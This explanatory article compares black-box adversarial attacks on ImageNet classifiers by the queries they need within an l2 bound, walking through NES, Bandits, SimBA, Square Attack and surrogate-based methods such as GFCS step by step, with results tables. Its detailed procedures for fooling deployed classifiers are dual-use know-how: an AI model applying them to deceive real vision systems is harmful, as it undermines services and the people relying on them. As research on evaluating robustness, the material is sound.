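# Comparing black-box adversarial attacks by the queries they need within a fixed l2 bound

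## What does it mean to rank attacks by the number of queries?

A black-box adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, using only the classifier's answers to images the attacker submits. Each submitted image, together with its answer, is one query. Researchers commonly rank these attacks by how few queries they need to find a mislabelled image within a fixed distance of the original. Published counts range from millions of queries per image for methods from 2017 to single digits for some from 2022, and papers from 2026 still use query counts to present new attacks.

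### Scores, adversarial examples and distance

A neural network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The length of this list is the input dimension, D, so an image of 299 × 299 pixels has D = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The network computes one score per class from the list and predicts the class with the highest score. Most experiments in this field use networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes. Some classifiers return raw scores, and others convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion does not change the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same.

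An adversarial example is an image that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly, but that the network mislabels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the phenomenon for neural networks, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such images as the result of small changes chosen to be the worst possible. Choosing them takes effort. Moving an image in a random direction until its label flips works, but Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reported that the resulting changes are orders of magnitude larger than those of typical attacks, and plainly visible.

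In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took a photograph that the network Inception-v3 labelled "bagel" with 97% confidence and altered it almost invisibly until the top class was "grand piano", which had started at 0.0006%. This was a targeted attack because they chose "grand piano" in advance. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success.

To say how slight a change is, the comparisons in question use the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to D numbers. If δ is the list of changes, then

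‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²).

Suppose a toy image has four values, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If an attack raises the first value to 0.5 and lowers the third to 0.1, the changes are 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0, and their l2 length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. On a real image, changes of the same length can look very different depending on how they are distributed. A change of length 5 spread evenly over 268,203 values moves each by less than 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A change of the same length could instead switch 25 values from fully dark to fully bright. Some papers use the l∞ norm, which is the size of the largest single change (0.4 in the toy image).

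### What the attacker can see and hold

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the scores change as each input value changes. A few steps along the gradient are often enough to produce an adversarial example. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient this way and has to rely on sending inputs to the victim model, the classifier under attack, and observing its outputs.

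Some of those answers are more informative than others. A score-based attack uses the victim's class scores, while a hard-label attack uses only the predicted class. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at one l∞ bound under three kinds of feedback. The median attack took 11,550 queries with the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the label. They used a different algorithm for each setting, so these counts give only a rough comparison of the kinds of feedback. Both kinds of attack now need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives figures of dozens of queries for powerful score-based attacks and thousands for hard-label attacks.

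The attacker may also have a surrogate model, a network that does a similar job to the victim and whose gradient they can compute. Adversarial examples often transfer: an image built to fool one network also fools another. The surrogate's gradient is therefore a good guess at a direction that will work on the victim, and computing it requires no queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, sorts the field by these assumptions: whether the attacker may query before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data.

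### Why researchers began to count

Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate the gradient, one input value at a time. Let L be a loss, a number that tracks how close the victim is to a mistake, and let eᵢ be the image with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. For a small step h,

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h.

Estimating the gradient this way takes one query for the unchanged image and one for each value. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) put the total for Inception-v3 at 268,204 queries. Chen and colleagues preferred a more accurate two-sided version, which moves each value up and then down and needs 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds a query, the two-sided version takes an hour and a half to compute one gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

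ZOO reduced the number of queries by updating 128 values at a time and searching first over coarse, low-resolution changes. Even so, the bagel attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, which at two queries per value comes to about 3.9 million queries. The ZOO results list success rates, l2 distances and running times, but not query counts.

Commercial services charge for predictions, so attacks that need more queries can cost more. Ilyas and colleagues pointed this out when they proposed a "query-limited" setting for attacks. The Clarifai image service charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions beyond a free allowance, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. A year later, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that some rival methods would cost up to $150 per image on Google's service. They also argued that an attack is less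 of a threat if a simple limit on queries can stop it.

Attacks could also use far fewer queries, because a successful attack does not need an accurate gradient. In an l∞ experiment in *Prior Convictions*, the researchers took a single step using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. The step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. The same paper set the pattern for reporting results at a fixed l2 bound. With a cap of 10,000 queries per image, the previous best method failed on 34.4% of images and averaged 2,938 queries where it succeeded, while the new method failed on 15.5% and averaged 1,858.

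Later attacks combined queries with surrogate models and needed far fewer queries. In *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022) compared their attack, GFCS, with three earlier lines of surrogate-assisted work. They described the common experimental setup as minimising the queries needed to find an adversarial example within an l2 bound. Against VGG-16, with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 6 queries and a success rate of 99.9%.

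### The test, stated formally

Write f_c(x) for the victim's score for class c on image x, and y for the correct class, which the victim predicts before the attack. Fix a bound ν and a query cap B. The attack must

find δ such that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ν and argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y,

where argmax_c picks out the class with the highest score. A targeted attack replaces the second condition with argmax_c f_c(x + δ) = t, for a class t fixed beforehand. The attack's result on x is Q, the number of queries it has sent when it finds such a δ. If it has sent B queries without finding one, it has failed on that image. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, state the score-based test in nearly the same terms, though for a general norm.

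Many score-based attacks repeatedly alter an image, query the victim model, and keep each change only if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The attack succeeds when the margin is negative. Suppose the victim gives a photograph of a cat 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", a margin of 0.30. The first alteration changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.45, which lowers the margin to 0.05, so the attack keeps it. A second alteration, on top of the first, gives 0.55 and 0.40, which raises the margin to 0.15, so the attack discards it. A third gives 0.45 and 0.48, and the victim now classifies the image as a dog. The attack has used four queries, including one for the original photograph and one for the discarded alteration.

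In *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019) count every input sent to the victim model as a query. One iteration of an attack may send several queries, and in ZOO it sent at least 256.

The definition treats distance only as pass or fail, so an attack that stops just inside the bound counts the same as one that stays far inside it. The image must also be classified correctly at the start, because one that the victim model already misclassifies would count as a success with no change. Guo and colleagues left such images out for this reason.

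A ranking also depends on eight choices that the experimenter must make and hold constant across attacks. The table shows the choices made in two of the studies above.

| Choice | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | Lord and colleagues, untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, VGG-16 | the same three networks |
| Images | 10,000 random ImageNet images | 2,000 random, correctly classified ImageNet images per victim |
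| Bound ν | a fixed l2 length | √(0.001·D), which grows with the image size |
| Query cap B | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Feedback | value of the loss | scores of all classes |
| Attacker's resources | queries, plus general assumptions about gradients | queries, plus one or four surrogates |
| Attack settings | grid search for each attack | published defaults, or better values where the team found them |
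| Summary statistic | mean over successes, failure rate | median, success rate, success curve |

*Prior Convictions* and the GFCS paper attack the same models with the same query cap, but most of their other experimental choices differ. On Inception-v3, the best attack in *Prior Convictions* averaged 1,858 queries, while GFCS with one surrogate had a median of 18. This ratio does not show a hundredfold advance in search technique, because the GFCS attacker also had a trained network and a mean is being compared with a median. Query counts are comparable within one experiment, but across experiments only to the extent that the eight choices match.

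### The other common task

Many papers on hard-label attacks turn the problem round. They fix the number of queries and look for the smallest perturbation:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the victim misclassifies x + δ, using at most B queries.

This suits how hard-label attacks often work. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the victim already assigns to a wrong class, however little it resembles the original, and then moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It has an adversarial example from the outset, so the question is how close to the original it can get. Brendel and colleagues, who introduced the attack, scored it by the median squared l2 distance over all test images.

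For a single image, both tasks can be described using a graph of the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far against the number of queries used. The curve never rises. The smallest-perturbation task measures its height at a chosen number of queries, while the fixed-bound test measures how many queries it takes to drop to ν. If one attack's curve lay below another's everywhere, that attack would do better on both measures.

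In practice the curves cross. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, ran two hard-label attacks from 2020, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, on 1,000 ImageNet images against the Inception-v4 network. HopSkipJump had the smaller mean distance after 2,000 queries (44.5, against 48.2 for Sign-OPT), but Sign-OPT had the smaller one after 10,000 (8.8 against 11.7).

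The same paper shows that the two criteria can rank attacks differently even on the same runs. Besides the mean distance, Xu and colleagues reported the success rate, which is the share of images within √(0.001·D) of the original, at each number of queries. Against CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, they compared their PARS-OPT with an earlier attack, Prior-OPT, giving both the same two surrogates. At 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had the smaller mean distance, 12.25 against 12.66, but Prior-OPT had brought slightly more images inside the bound, 65.6% against 65.1%. That gap is too small to call Prior-OPT better, but the rankings can differ because progress on images that are still far outside the bound lowers the mean distance without changing the success rate.

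The two tasks also suit different kinds of attack. According to Suya and colleagues, attacks that estimate gradients do better at shrinking perturbations, while attacks that don't estimate them tend to do better at a fixed bound, especially in the l∞ norm. Doing well on one task is therefore weak evidence that an attack will do well on the other.

Recent hard-label work often mixes the two formats. *GuidedRay* (2026) minimises the perturbation under a query cap, then counts a run as successful only if the result lies within a preset bound. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) fully adopts the fixed-bound format and compares hard-label attacks at an l2 bound of 5.

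## How do the compared attacks spend their queries?

A score-based attack can use its queries in two ways. It can estimate a gradient by measuring how the victim's scores respond to several tiny changes before it updates the image, or it can search at random by trying full steps and keeping those that help. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still divides score-based attacks into these two kinds. Either kind can use a surrogate model.

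Below, x₀ is the original image, x is the current one, and L is a loss that rises as the victim gets closer to a mistake (minus the margin is a common choice). If a candidate x′ lies further than ν from x₀, projection shortens the change without turning it:

Π(x′) = x₀ + ν · (x′ − x₀) / ‖x′ − x₀‖₂.

### Measuring first, then moving

ZOO, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, measured the slope of the loss along one input value at a time. The same measurement works along any direction u. For a small number σ,

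(L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ ≈ u · ∇L(x),

which is the slope of the loss along u. An attacker who can't afford 268,203 slopes can measure a few random ones and accept a rough estimate of the gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2018 with a method called Natural Evolution Strategies, or NES. It draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ from a Gaussian distribution and queries the victim on both sides of the image along each:

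g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

NES estimates the gradient g as a sum of n directions, each weighted by the slope of the loss along it, so a direction that lowers the loss is reversed. Each estimate takes 2n queries. The attack then takes one step of length ε along g and projects the result back within the l2 bound, x ← Π(x + ε·g/‖g‖₂). The original l∞ version uses only the signs of g. A cap of B queries allows about B/(2n) steps. In the l2 experiments in *Prior Convictions*, NES used 10 queries per estimate, so a cap of 10,000 allowed at most 1,000 steps.

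These estimates are very rough. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. An estimate from n random directions in D dimensions has a cosine similarity of about √(n/D) with the true gradient. For five directions and Inception-v3's 268,203 input dimensions, that is about 0.004. The attack still works because a short step of length ε changes the loss by roughly ε times the gradient's length times the cosine similarity. This change is small but usually positive, and it adds up over hundreds of steps.

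*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) still uses NES, with eight queries per step, to illustrate score-based attacks on a toy classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Prior Convictions* that a cleverer estimator than NES could not get more out of the same queries if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. They treated each measured slope as one linear equation about the unknown gradient. Least squares is the optimal way to solve such a system, and they proved that NES gives nearly the same answer. The bound in their proof is loose for images of this size, but a handful of random directions in 268,203 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so least squares would change the NES estimate very little.

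Further progress therefore meant using prior knowledge, and *Prior Convictions* identified two kinds. The time prior is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Successive gradients along the path of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The data prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values.

The resulting attack, Bandits, takes its name from a branch of optimisation in which a player learns only the outcome of the move it made. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient and carries the guess over from step to step, which is how it uses the time prior. In each round it moves the image along the guess, x ← Π(x + ε·v/‖v‖₂). It also draws a random direction u and queries two nearby images to correct the guess:

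v ← v + η · [L(x + h(v + su)) − L(x + h(v − su))] / (hs) · u,

where h, s and η are small fixed numbers. If tilting the guess towards u raises the loss more than tilting it away, v moves towards u.

To use the data prior, Bandits stores one value of v per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels, then enlarges v to the size of the image. This divides the number of unknowns by 36, to about 7,450. By the √(n/D) rule, a random direction captures up to six times as much of the gradient, if the gradient is that smooth. The data prior mattered more than the time prior in the l2 experiments. On Inception-v3, the failure rate fell from 34.4% to 15.5%, and the time prior alone accounts for only 4 points of that fall.

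Bandits uses two queries per round, compared with ten for NES. However, the published pseudocode also checks in every round whether the victim still classifies the image correctly, which adds one query per round if counted strictly.

### Moving first

Guo and colleagues observed that if the image is already close to a decision boundary, the exact direction of travel hardly matters. Their attack, SimBA, never estimates a gradient. It picks an unused direction q at random from a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. It queries x + εq and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. If not, it queries x − εq and applies the same rule. If neither change helps, it moves on to another direction.

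Testing a direction takes one query if the first sign works and two otherwise. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Because the directions are perpendicular, no step can cancel an earlier one, and the total change grows only with the square root of the number of steps kept.

Trying steps directly, as SimBA does, gains no more from each query than estimating the gradient first, at least if the directions are purely random. A random direction has an average cosine similarity of about 0.0015 with Inception-v3's gradient, ignoring the sign. In ten queries SimBA tries six or seven directions, which together raise the loss by about 0.010 times ε times the gradient's length and move the image a distance of 2.6ε. The gain per unit of distance is therefore about 0.004 times the gradient's length, roughly the same as for an NES step that uses ten queries. Any advantage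 for SimBA has to come from moving further per query or from choosing directions that are better than random.

Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the pixel basis, each direction changes one colour of one pixel. The other set uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves, and SimBA-DCT starts with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the DCT directions but only 73% of the pixel directions. The smooth waves exploit the same regularity as the tiles in Bandits, but they also restrict the search. In untargeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had a lower median query count than the pixel version, 582 against 944, but also a lower success rate.

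Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, criticised SimBA for taking only small steps that it can't undo. Their attack uses random search. It proposes a random change, queries the result once, and keeps the change if the loss improves. In the l2 version, every proposal has the full length ν before the attack clips pixel values to the valid range.

Square Attack begins by covering the image with a 5 × 5 grid of patterned tiles, scaled to a total length of ν. Even the first altered image it sends is therefore at the bound. Any later change has to take length from somewhere else, so each iteration works as follows:

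1. Choose two square windows of the same size at random positions.
2. Erase the existing change in the second window.
3. Add a new pattern to the change in the first window. The pattern has two adjacent peaks of opposite sign that fade with distance from their centres, and each colour gets a random overall sign.
4. Rescale the first window so that it uses up the length freed by the second, as well as any length that clipping removed earlier.
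5. Query the new image, and keep it if the loss improves.

Squared lengths add, so if the first window held a change of length 4, the second held a change of length 3, and the total change was already at the l2 bound, the first window ends up with a change of length 5 (4² + 3² = 5²).

The windows shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the area of the window halves at iterations 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, and then at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If the first windows cover 10% of a 224 × 224 image, they are about 71 pixels wide, and the last ones are about 4 pixels wide. The attack therefore tests large rearrangements first and small corrections later. Each iteration uses one query, since the attack doesn't try the opposite sign when a proposal fails.

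### What a surrogate adds

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, added a surrogate's gradient to the measuring approach. Their starting point, the random gradient-free method or RGF, resembles NES but measures on one side only, so q directions cost q queries plus one for the current image. Their attack, P-RGF (the P stands for "prior-guided"), tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient v, scaled to length 1:

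uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is a random direction perpendicular to v. At λ = 1 the attack relies on the surrogate entirely, and at λ = 1/D it is back to plain RGF.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. P-RGF estimates α from queries. One query along v gives the slope in that direction, and ten queries along random directions give the length of the victim's gradient. Since this length changes slowly, the attack measures it only every tenth step. Cheng and colleagues then derived the best λ as a formula. It reaches 1 as soon as

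α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2).

With P-RGF's setting of q = 50 and Inception-v3 as the victim, the threshold is an α of 0.019, which means an angle of 88.9 degrees between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. Fifty random directions alone would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.014, so a surrogate gradient that is almost perpendicular to the true one can still be more useful. Above the threshold, P-RGF skips the fifty queries and steps along the surrogate gradient v. It does this less often as an attack goes on, because the surrogate's gradient agrees less well with the victim's in later steps.

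When the surrogate isn't good enough by itself, P-RGF falls back on random directions in the full input space. Lord and colleagues explained why this is wasteful. For a small change δ, a network is close to linear:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

Here f(x) is the list of class scores, and J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those scores with respect to the input. For Inception-v3, J has 1,000 rows, one per class, and 268,203 columns, one per input value. If a change δ is perpendicular to every row, then Jδ = 0 and no score changes, to this approximation. The rows span at most 1,000 dimensions, so at least 267,203 of the 268,203 dimensions have no effect on the scores. On average, only 0.37% of a random direction's squared length lies in the span of the rows, the part that affects the scores.

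The attacker doesn't know which 1,000 dimensions matter for the victim, and finding out would take many queries. But the attacker can compute the dimensions that matter for the surrogate and search those instead. This saves queries only if the two networks respond to similar features. Two unrelated 1,000-dimensional subspaces of such a large space would barely overlap, so searching one would reveal almost nothing about the other.

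Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, provided evidence that trained networks do overlap in this way. Their method, output-diversified sampling or ODS, picks a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and follows the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's scores:

d = ∇ₓ(w · f(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · f(x))‖₂.

This direction is a random mixture of the rows of the surrogate's J, so it always lies in the subspace that affects the surrogate's outputs. Tashiro and colleagues computed such directions on a VGG-19 and applied them to a ResNet-50. The victim's outputs for different samples were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for Gaussian noise. The effect disappeared when they used networks with random weights as surrogates, so the small number of dimensions does not produce it without the networks' shared training.

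ODS can replace the random directions in other attacks. SimBA-ODS tests +ε and −ε along an ODS direction, which it recomputes at the current image each time. With four surrogates, it reduced SimBA's mean from 909 queries to 242 in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. ODS-RGF uses eleven queries per gradient estimate, one for the current image and one for each of ten ODS directions. Every median that Lord and colleagues report for ODS-RGF on ImageNet (33, 44 or 77) is therefore a multiple of eleven.

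Lord and colleagues also tried preparing directions in advance. They collected adversarial examples for a sample of images, extracted the main directions of variation, and gave these to SimBA as a fixed set. This set worked much better than individual pixels but no better overall than the DCT waves, which need no surrogate. An attack that recomputed the surrogate's gradient at every step was far more efficient than either. Much of a surrogate's value therefore comes from its gradients on the particular image under attack.

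Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, used the surrogate differently. Their SimBA+ changes one smoothed pixel at a time and tries both signs, as SimBA does, but it chooses each pixel with probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there. SimBA++ adds a larger jump every 20 iterations. It runs ten steps of a transfer attack on the surrogate, which takes no queries, and then uses one query to check whether the result helped. SimBA++ fooled Inception-v3 on 99.2% of images, compared with only 49.0% for the transfer attack alone, which gives the search a good start and helps it when it gets stuck.

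Their full method, LeBA, also trains the surrogate during the attack. Each trial of a pixel produces two images and the victim's probability of the correct class for both. LeBA stores these results, including those of failed trials, and updates the surrogate whenever it has 24. The main part of the update adjusts the surrogate's gradient g so that

g · (x′ − x) ≈ γ · (log P′ − log P),

where P and P′ are the victim's probabilities before and after the change, and γ corrects for a difference in scale. A smaller part adjusts the surrogate's own probabilities to match the victim's. None of this needs extra queries. On Inception-v3, LeBA averaged 243.8 queries, against 295.7 for SimBA++.

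Training the surrogate during an attack also reduces the queries needed for later images. Yang and colleagues trained it while attacking 1,000 images, then froze it and attacked 1,000 new ones. The attack used a mean of 151.3 queries on the new images, compared with 183.0 for the original surrogate. The query count for one image can therefore depend on queries the attacker made on earlier images.

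GFCS, the attack by Lord and colleagues, needs no training during the attack. The name stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", where the coimage is the subspace spanned by the rows of J. The attack first queries the original image, which shows the victim's top class and its runner-up. It then repeats these steps until the victim makes a mistake or the queries run out:

1. Pick a surrogate at random. At the current image, compute the gradient of its score for the runner-up minus its score for the top class, and scale the gradient to length 1. Call it q.
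2. Query Π(x + εq). If the victim's margin falls, move there and start again with the full set of surrogates.
3. If it doesn't fall, query Π(x − εq) and apply the same rule.
4. If neither sign helps, repeat with a surrogate not yet tried at this image.
5. If every surrogate has failed, draw ODS directions from randomly chosen surrogates and test both signs of each, until one lowers the margin. Then return to the first step.

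The gradient in the first step is an ODS direction with weight 1 for the runner-up, −1 for the top class and 0 for the other 998. GFCS therefore starts with the most promising single direction and widens the search to 1,000 dimensions only when that fails. An earlier preprint also tried surrogate gradients first but then fell back on random directions in the whole input space. Lord and colleagues attribute the preprint's much weaker results to that fallback.

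Both stages are necessary. With one surrogate and no ODS fallback, GFCS succeeded on 58.55% of images against VGG-16, 75.90% against ResNet-50 and 38.25% against Inception-v3. With four surrogates to try in turn and still no fallback, those rates rose to 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%.

The table gives the number of queries each attack uses per step, counting every input that its formulas require, with the step lengths from the l2 experiments described above. NES and Bandits need one more query per step if the attacker checks for success after each step.

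| Attack | Queries per step | Step length ε |
|---|---|---|
| NES, in *Prior Convictions* | 10 | 0.3 |
| Bandits | 2 | 0.5 |
| SimBA | 1 or 2 per direction | 0.2 |
| Square Attack | 1 | none; proposals have length ν |
| P-RGF | 52, or 2 if it uses the surrogate's gradient alone; 10 more every tenth step | 2 |
| SimBA-ODS | 1 or 2 per direction | 0.2 |
| ODS-RGF | 11 | 0.5 |
| SimBA++ and LeBA | 1 or 2 per pixel; 1 per transfer attempt | 0.1 times the smoothed pixel |
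| GFCS | 1 or 2 per direction | 2 |

### One image, query by query

Suppose the victim gives a photograph of a cat a margin of 0.300, which SimBA and GFCS both try to lower. The table below follows each attack through its first ten queries, using invented but plausible numbers and one surrogate for GFCS. SimBA's directions are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the signs show which way the attack steps.

| Query | SimBA sends | Margin | GFCS sends | Margin |
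|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original image | 0.300 | original image | 0.300 |
| 2 | +q₁ | 0.304, discard | +surrogate gradient | 0.170, keep |
| 3 | −q₁ | 0.296, keep | +new surrogate gradient | 0.060, keep |
| 4 | +q₂ | 0.291, keep | +new surrogate gradient | 0.090, discard |
| 5 | +q₃ | 0.293, discard | −same gradient | 0.130, discard |
| 6 | −q₃ | 0.292, discard | +first ODS direction | 0.080, discard |
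| 7 | +q₄ | 0.287, keep | −first ODS direction | 0.070, discard |
| 8 | +q₅ | 0.290, discard | +second ODS direction | 0.100, discard |
| 9 | −q₅ | 0.284, keep | −second ODS direction | 0.030, keep |
| 10 | +q₆ | 0.280, keep | +new surrogate gradient | −0.020, success |

SimBA has used nine queries on six directions, or 1.5 per direction. Five of the directions lowered the margin, by a total of 0.020, while the third direction did not lower it with either sign. At this rate, the attack would need about 126 more queries.

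GFCS finished after ten queries, with one used on the original image, five on surrogate gradients and four on ODS directions. It kept four steps of length 2, so the final image is at most 8 from the original. The usual bound for Inception-v3 is 16.4, so projection was never needed. The attacker also computed six gradients on the surrogate, which the query count doesn't include.

Most real images need the ODS fallback less than this one does. In Lord and colleagues' untargeted attacks, a large group of images took only about ten queries or fewer, almost entirely using surrogate gradients. On images that needed both stages, the ODS stage typically used about ten times as many queries as the gradient stage. Targeted attacks relied on ODS more. Gradients alone were enough for a large minority of the images, and the rest needed ODS at least once.

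## How does the choice of bound change the result?

An attack that is allowed to change an image more needs fewer queries to fool the victim, so a query count means little without the l2 bound ν. On ImageNet, most l2 comparisons use either ν = 5 or ν = √(0.001·D), which is about 2.5 to 3.3 times as large.

### The bounds in use

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 normally take images of 224 × 224 pixels, for which D = 150,528 and √(0.001·D) = 12.27. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, which gives 16.38. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, the formula gives 1.75.

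To compare these bounds on a common scale, divide ν by √D. This gives the root-mean-square change, the amount each value would move if the attack spread its change evenly. For ν = √(0.001·D), this change is √0.001 ≈ 0.032 at any image size, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. For ν = 5, it is 3.3 steps at 224 × 224 and 2.5 steps at 299 × 299. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 5 would allow 23 steps.

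Scaling the bound with √D makes sense because it keeps the bound equally strict as images grow. Suppose an image doubles in width and height because each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels. A perturbation enlarged in the same way looks the same, but each squared change now occurs four times, so its l2 length doubles. √D also doubles, so a perturbation that met the formula's bound before the enlargement still meets it afterwards. A fixed bound gets stricter as images grow, so ν = 5 at 299 × 299 is as strict as ν = 3.75 at 224 × 224.

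The table lists the bounds in the main papers. The last column gives the root-mean-square change at the bound, in steps of 1/255.

| Paper | Bound ν | Input size | Pixel scale | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | no figure; calls 4 typical | 299 for Inception-v3 | 0 to 1 | 2.0 if ν = 4 |
| Guo and colleagues | none; average lengths of 3.98 (SimBA) and 3.06 (SimBA-DCT) | 224 | 0 to 1, implied | 2.6 and 2.0 at those averages |
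| Cheng and colleagues | √(0.001·D), or 16.38 for Inception-v3 | 299 for Inception-v3 | 0 to 1 | 8.1 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 5 | 224 and 299 | 0 to 1 | 3.3 and 2.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16.37 | 299 for every victim | 0 to 1 | 8.1 |
| Lord and colleagues, main tests | 12.27, 16.38 and 1.75 | 224, 299 and 32 | 0 to 1, implied | 8.1 |
| Lord and colleagues, rerun | 5 | 224 | 0 to 1, implied | 3.3 |

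A bound's numerical value depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ν = 5 would become 1,275 and ν = 12.27 would become 3,129.

*Prior Convictions* doesn't state its l2 bound, but it was probably 5. When Guo and colleagues ran Bandits with its default settings, the perturbations had an average length of 5.00, as we would expect if most of them ended at a bound of 5.

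The bound also depends on image size, even when the formula is the same. Yang and colleagues resized all images to 299 × 299, so their bound for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 was 16.37. Lord and colleagues kept each network's own input size, so their bound for the same two networks was 12.27.

A fixed l2 bound also distorts comparisons between victim models. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues at ν = 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images against Inception-v3 but on less than 1% against ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Part of that gap is because Inception-v3 takes larger images, on which the same bound allows a quarter less change per value. Inception-v3 was also the hardest of the three to attack under an l∞ bound, which does not depend on image size, but the failure rate was only 0.3%.

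Both conventions remain in use in hard-label papers from 2025 and 2026.

### How strongly results depend on the bound

The clearest measurement of how the bound affects query counts comes from the l∞ norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on ImageNet at an l∞ bound of 0.05 (12.75/255), and again at a bound 3.2 times smaller (4/255) to make the perturbations imperceptible. The median number of queries rose from 11 to 213 on ResNet-50, from 24 to 391 on Inception-v3, and from 1 to 115 on VGG. A median of 1 means that the attack's starting pattern was usually enough. The failure rate barely changed on VGG and ResNet-50, but rose from 0.3% to 5.4% on Inception-v3.

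No such pair of query counts exists for the two l2 bounds, but two papers ran three of the same attacks on Inception-v3, one paper at each bound. Both used 1,000 images and a cap of 10,000 queries, and both averaged queries over successful attacks only.

| Attack | ν = 5, Andriushchenko and colleagues | ν = 16.37, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8% failed, mean 1,486 | 2.3% failed, mean 836 |
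| SimBA | 35.5% failed, mean 651 | 2.2% failed, mean 875 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% failed, mean 1,100 | 0.6% failed, mean 352 |

With a bound of ν = 5, SimBA failed more than three times as often as Bandits, but at 16.37 they failed equally often. Square Attack had the lowest failure rate at both bounds. The two studies also used different images and copies of the network, and SimBA searched along cosine waves in one and smoothed pixels in the other, so the bound alone may not explain the change. Still, Bandits and Square Attack needed far fewer queries at the looser bound, as expected.

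SimBA's mean query count, by contrast, rose from 651 to 875, probably because many difficult images counted as failures at ν = 5 and were therefore left out of the mean. At the looser bound, SimBA succeeded on most of them, but only after many queries.

Small differences in the bound can also change how attacks rank. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained to resist l∞ attacks. They measured the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. They included projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that follows the network's true gradient, and ran it from 100 random starting points per image.

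| Attack | ν = 2 | ν = 2.5 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

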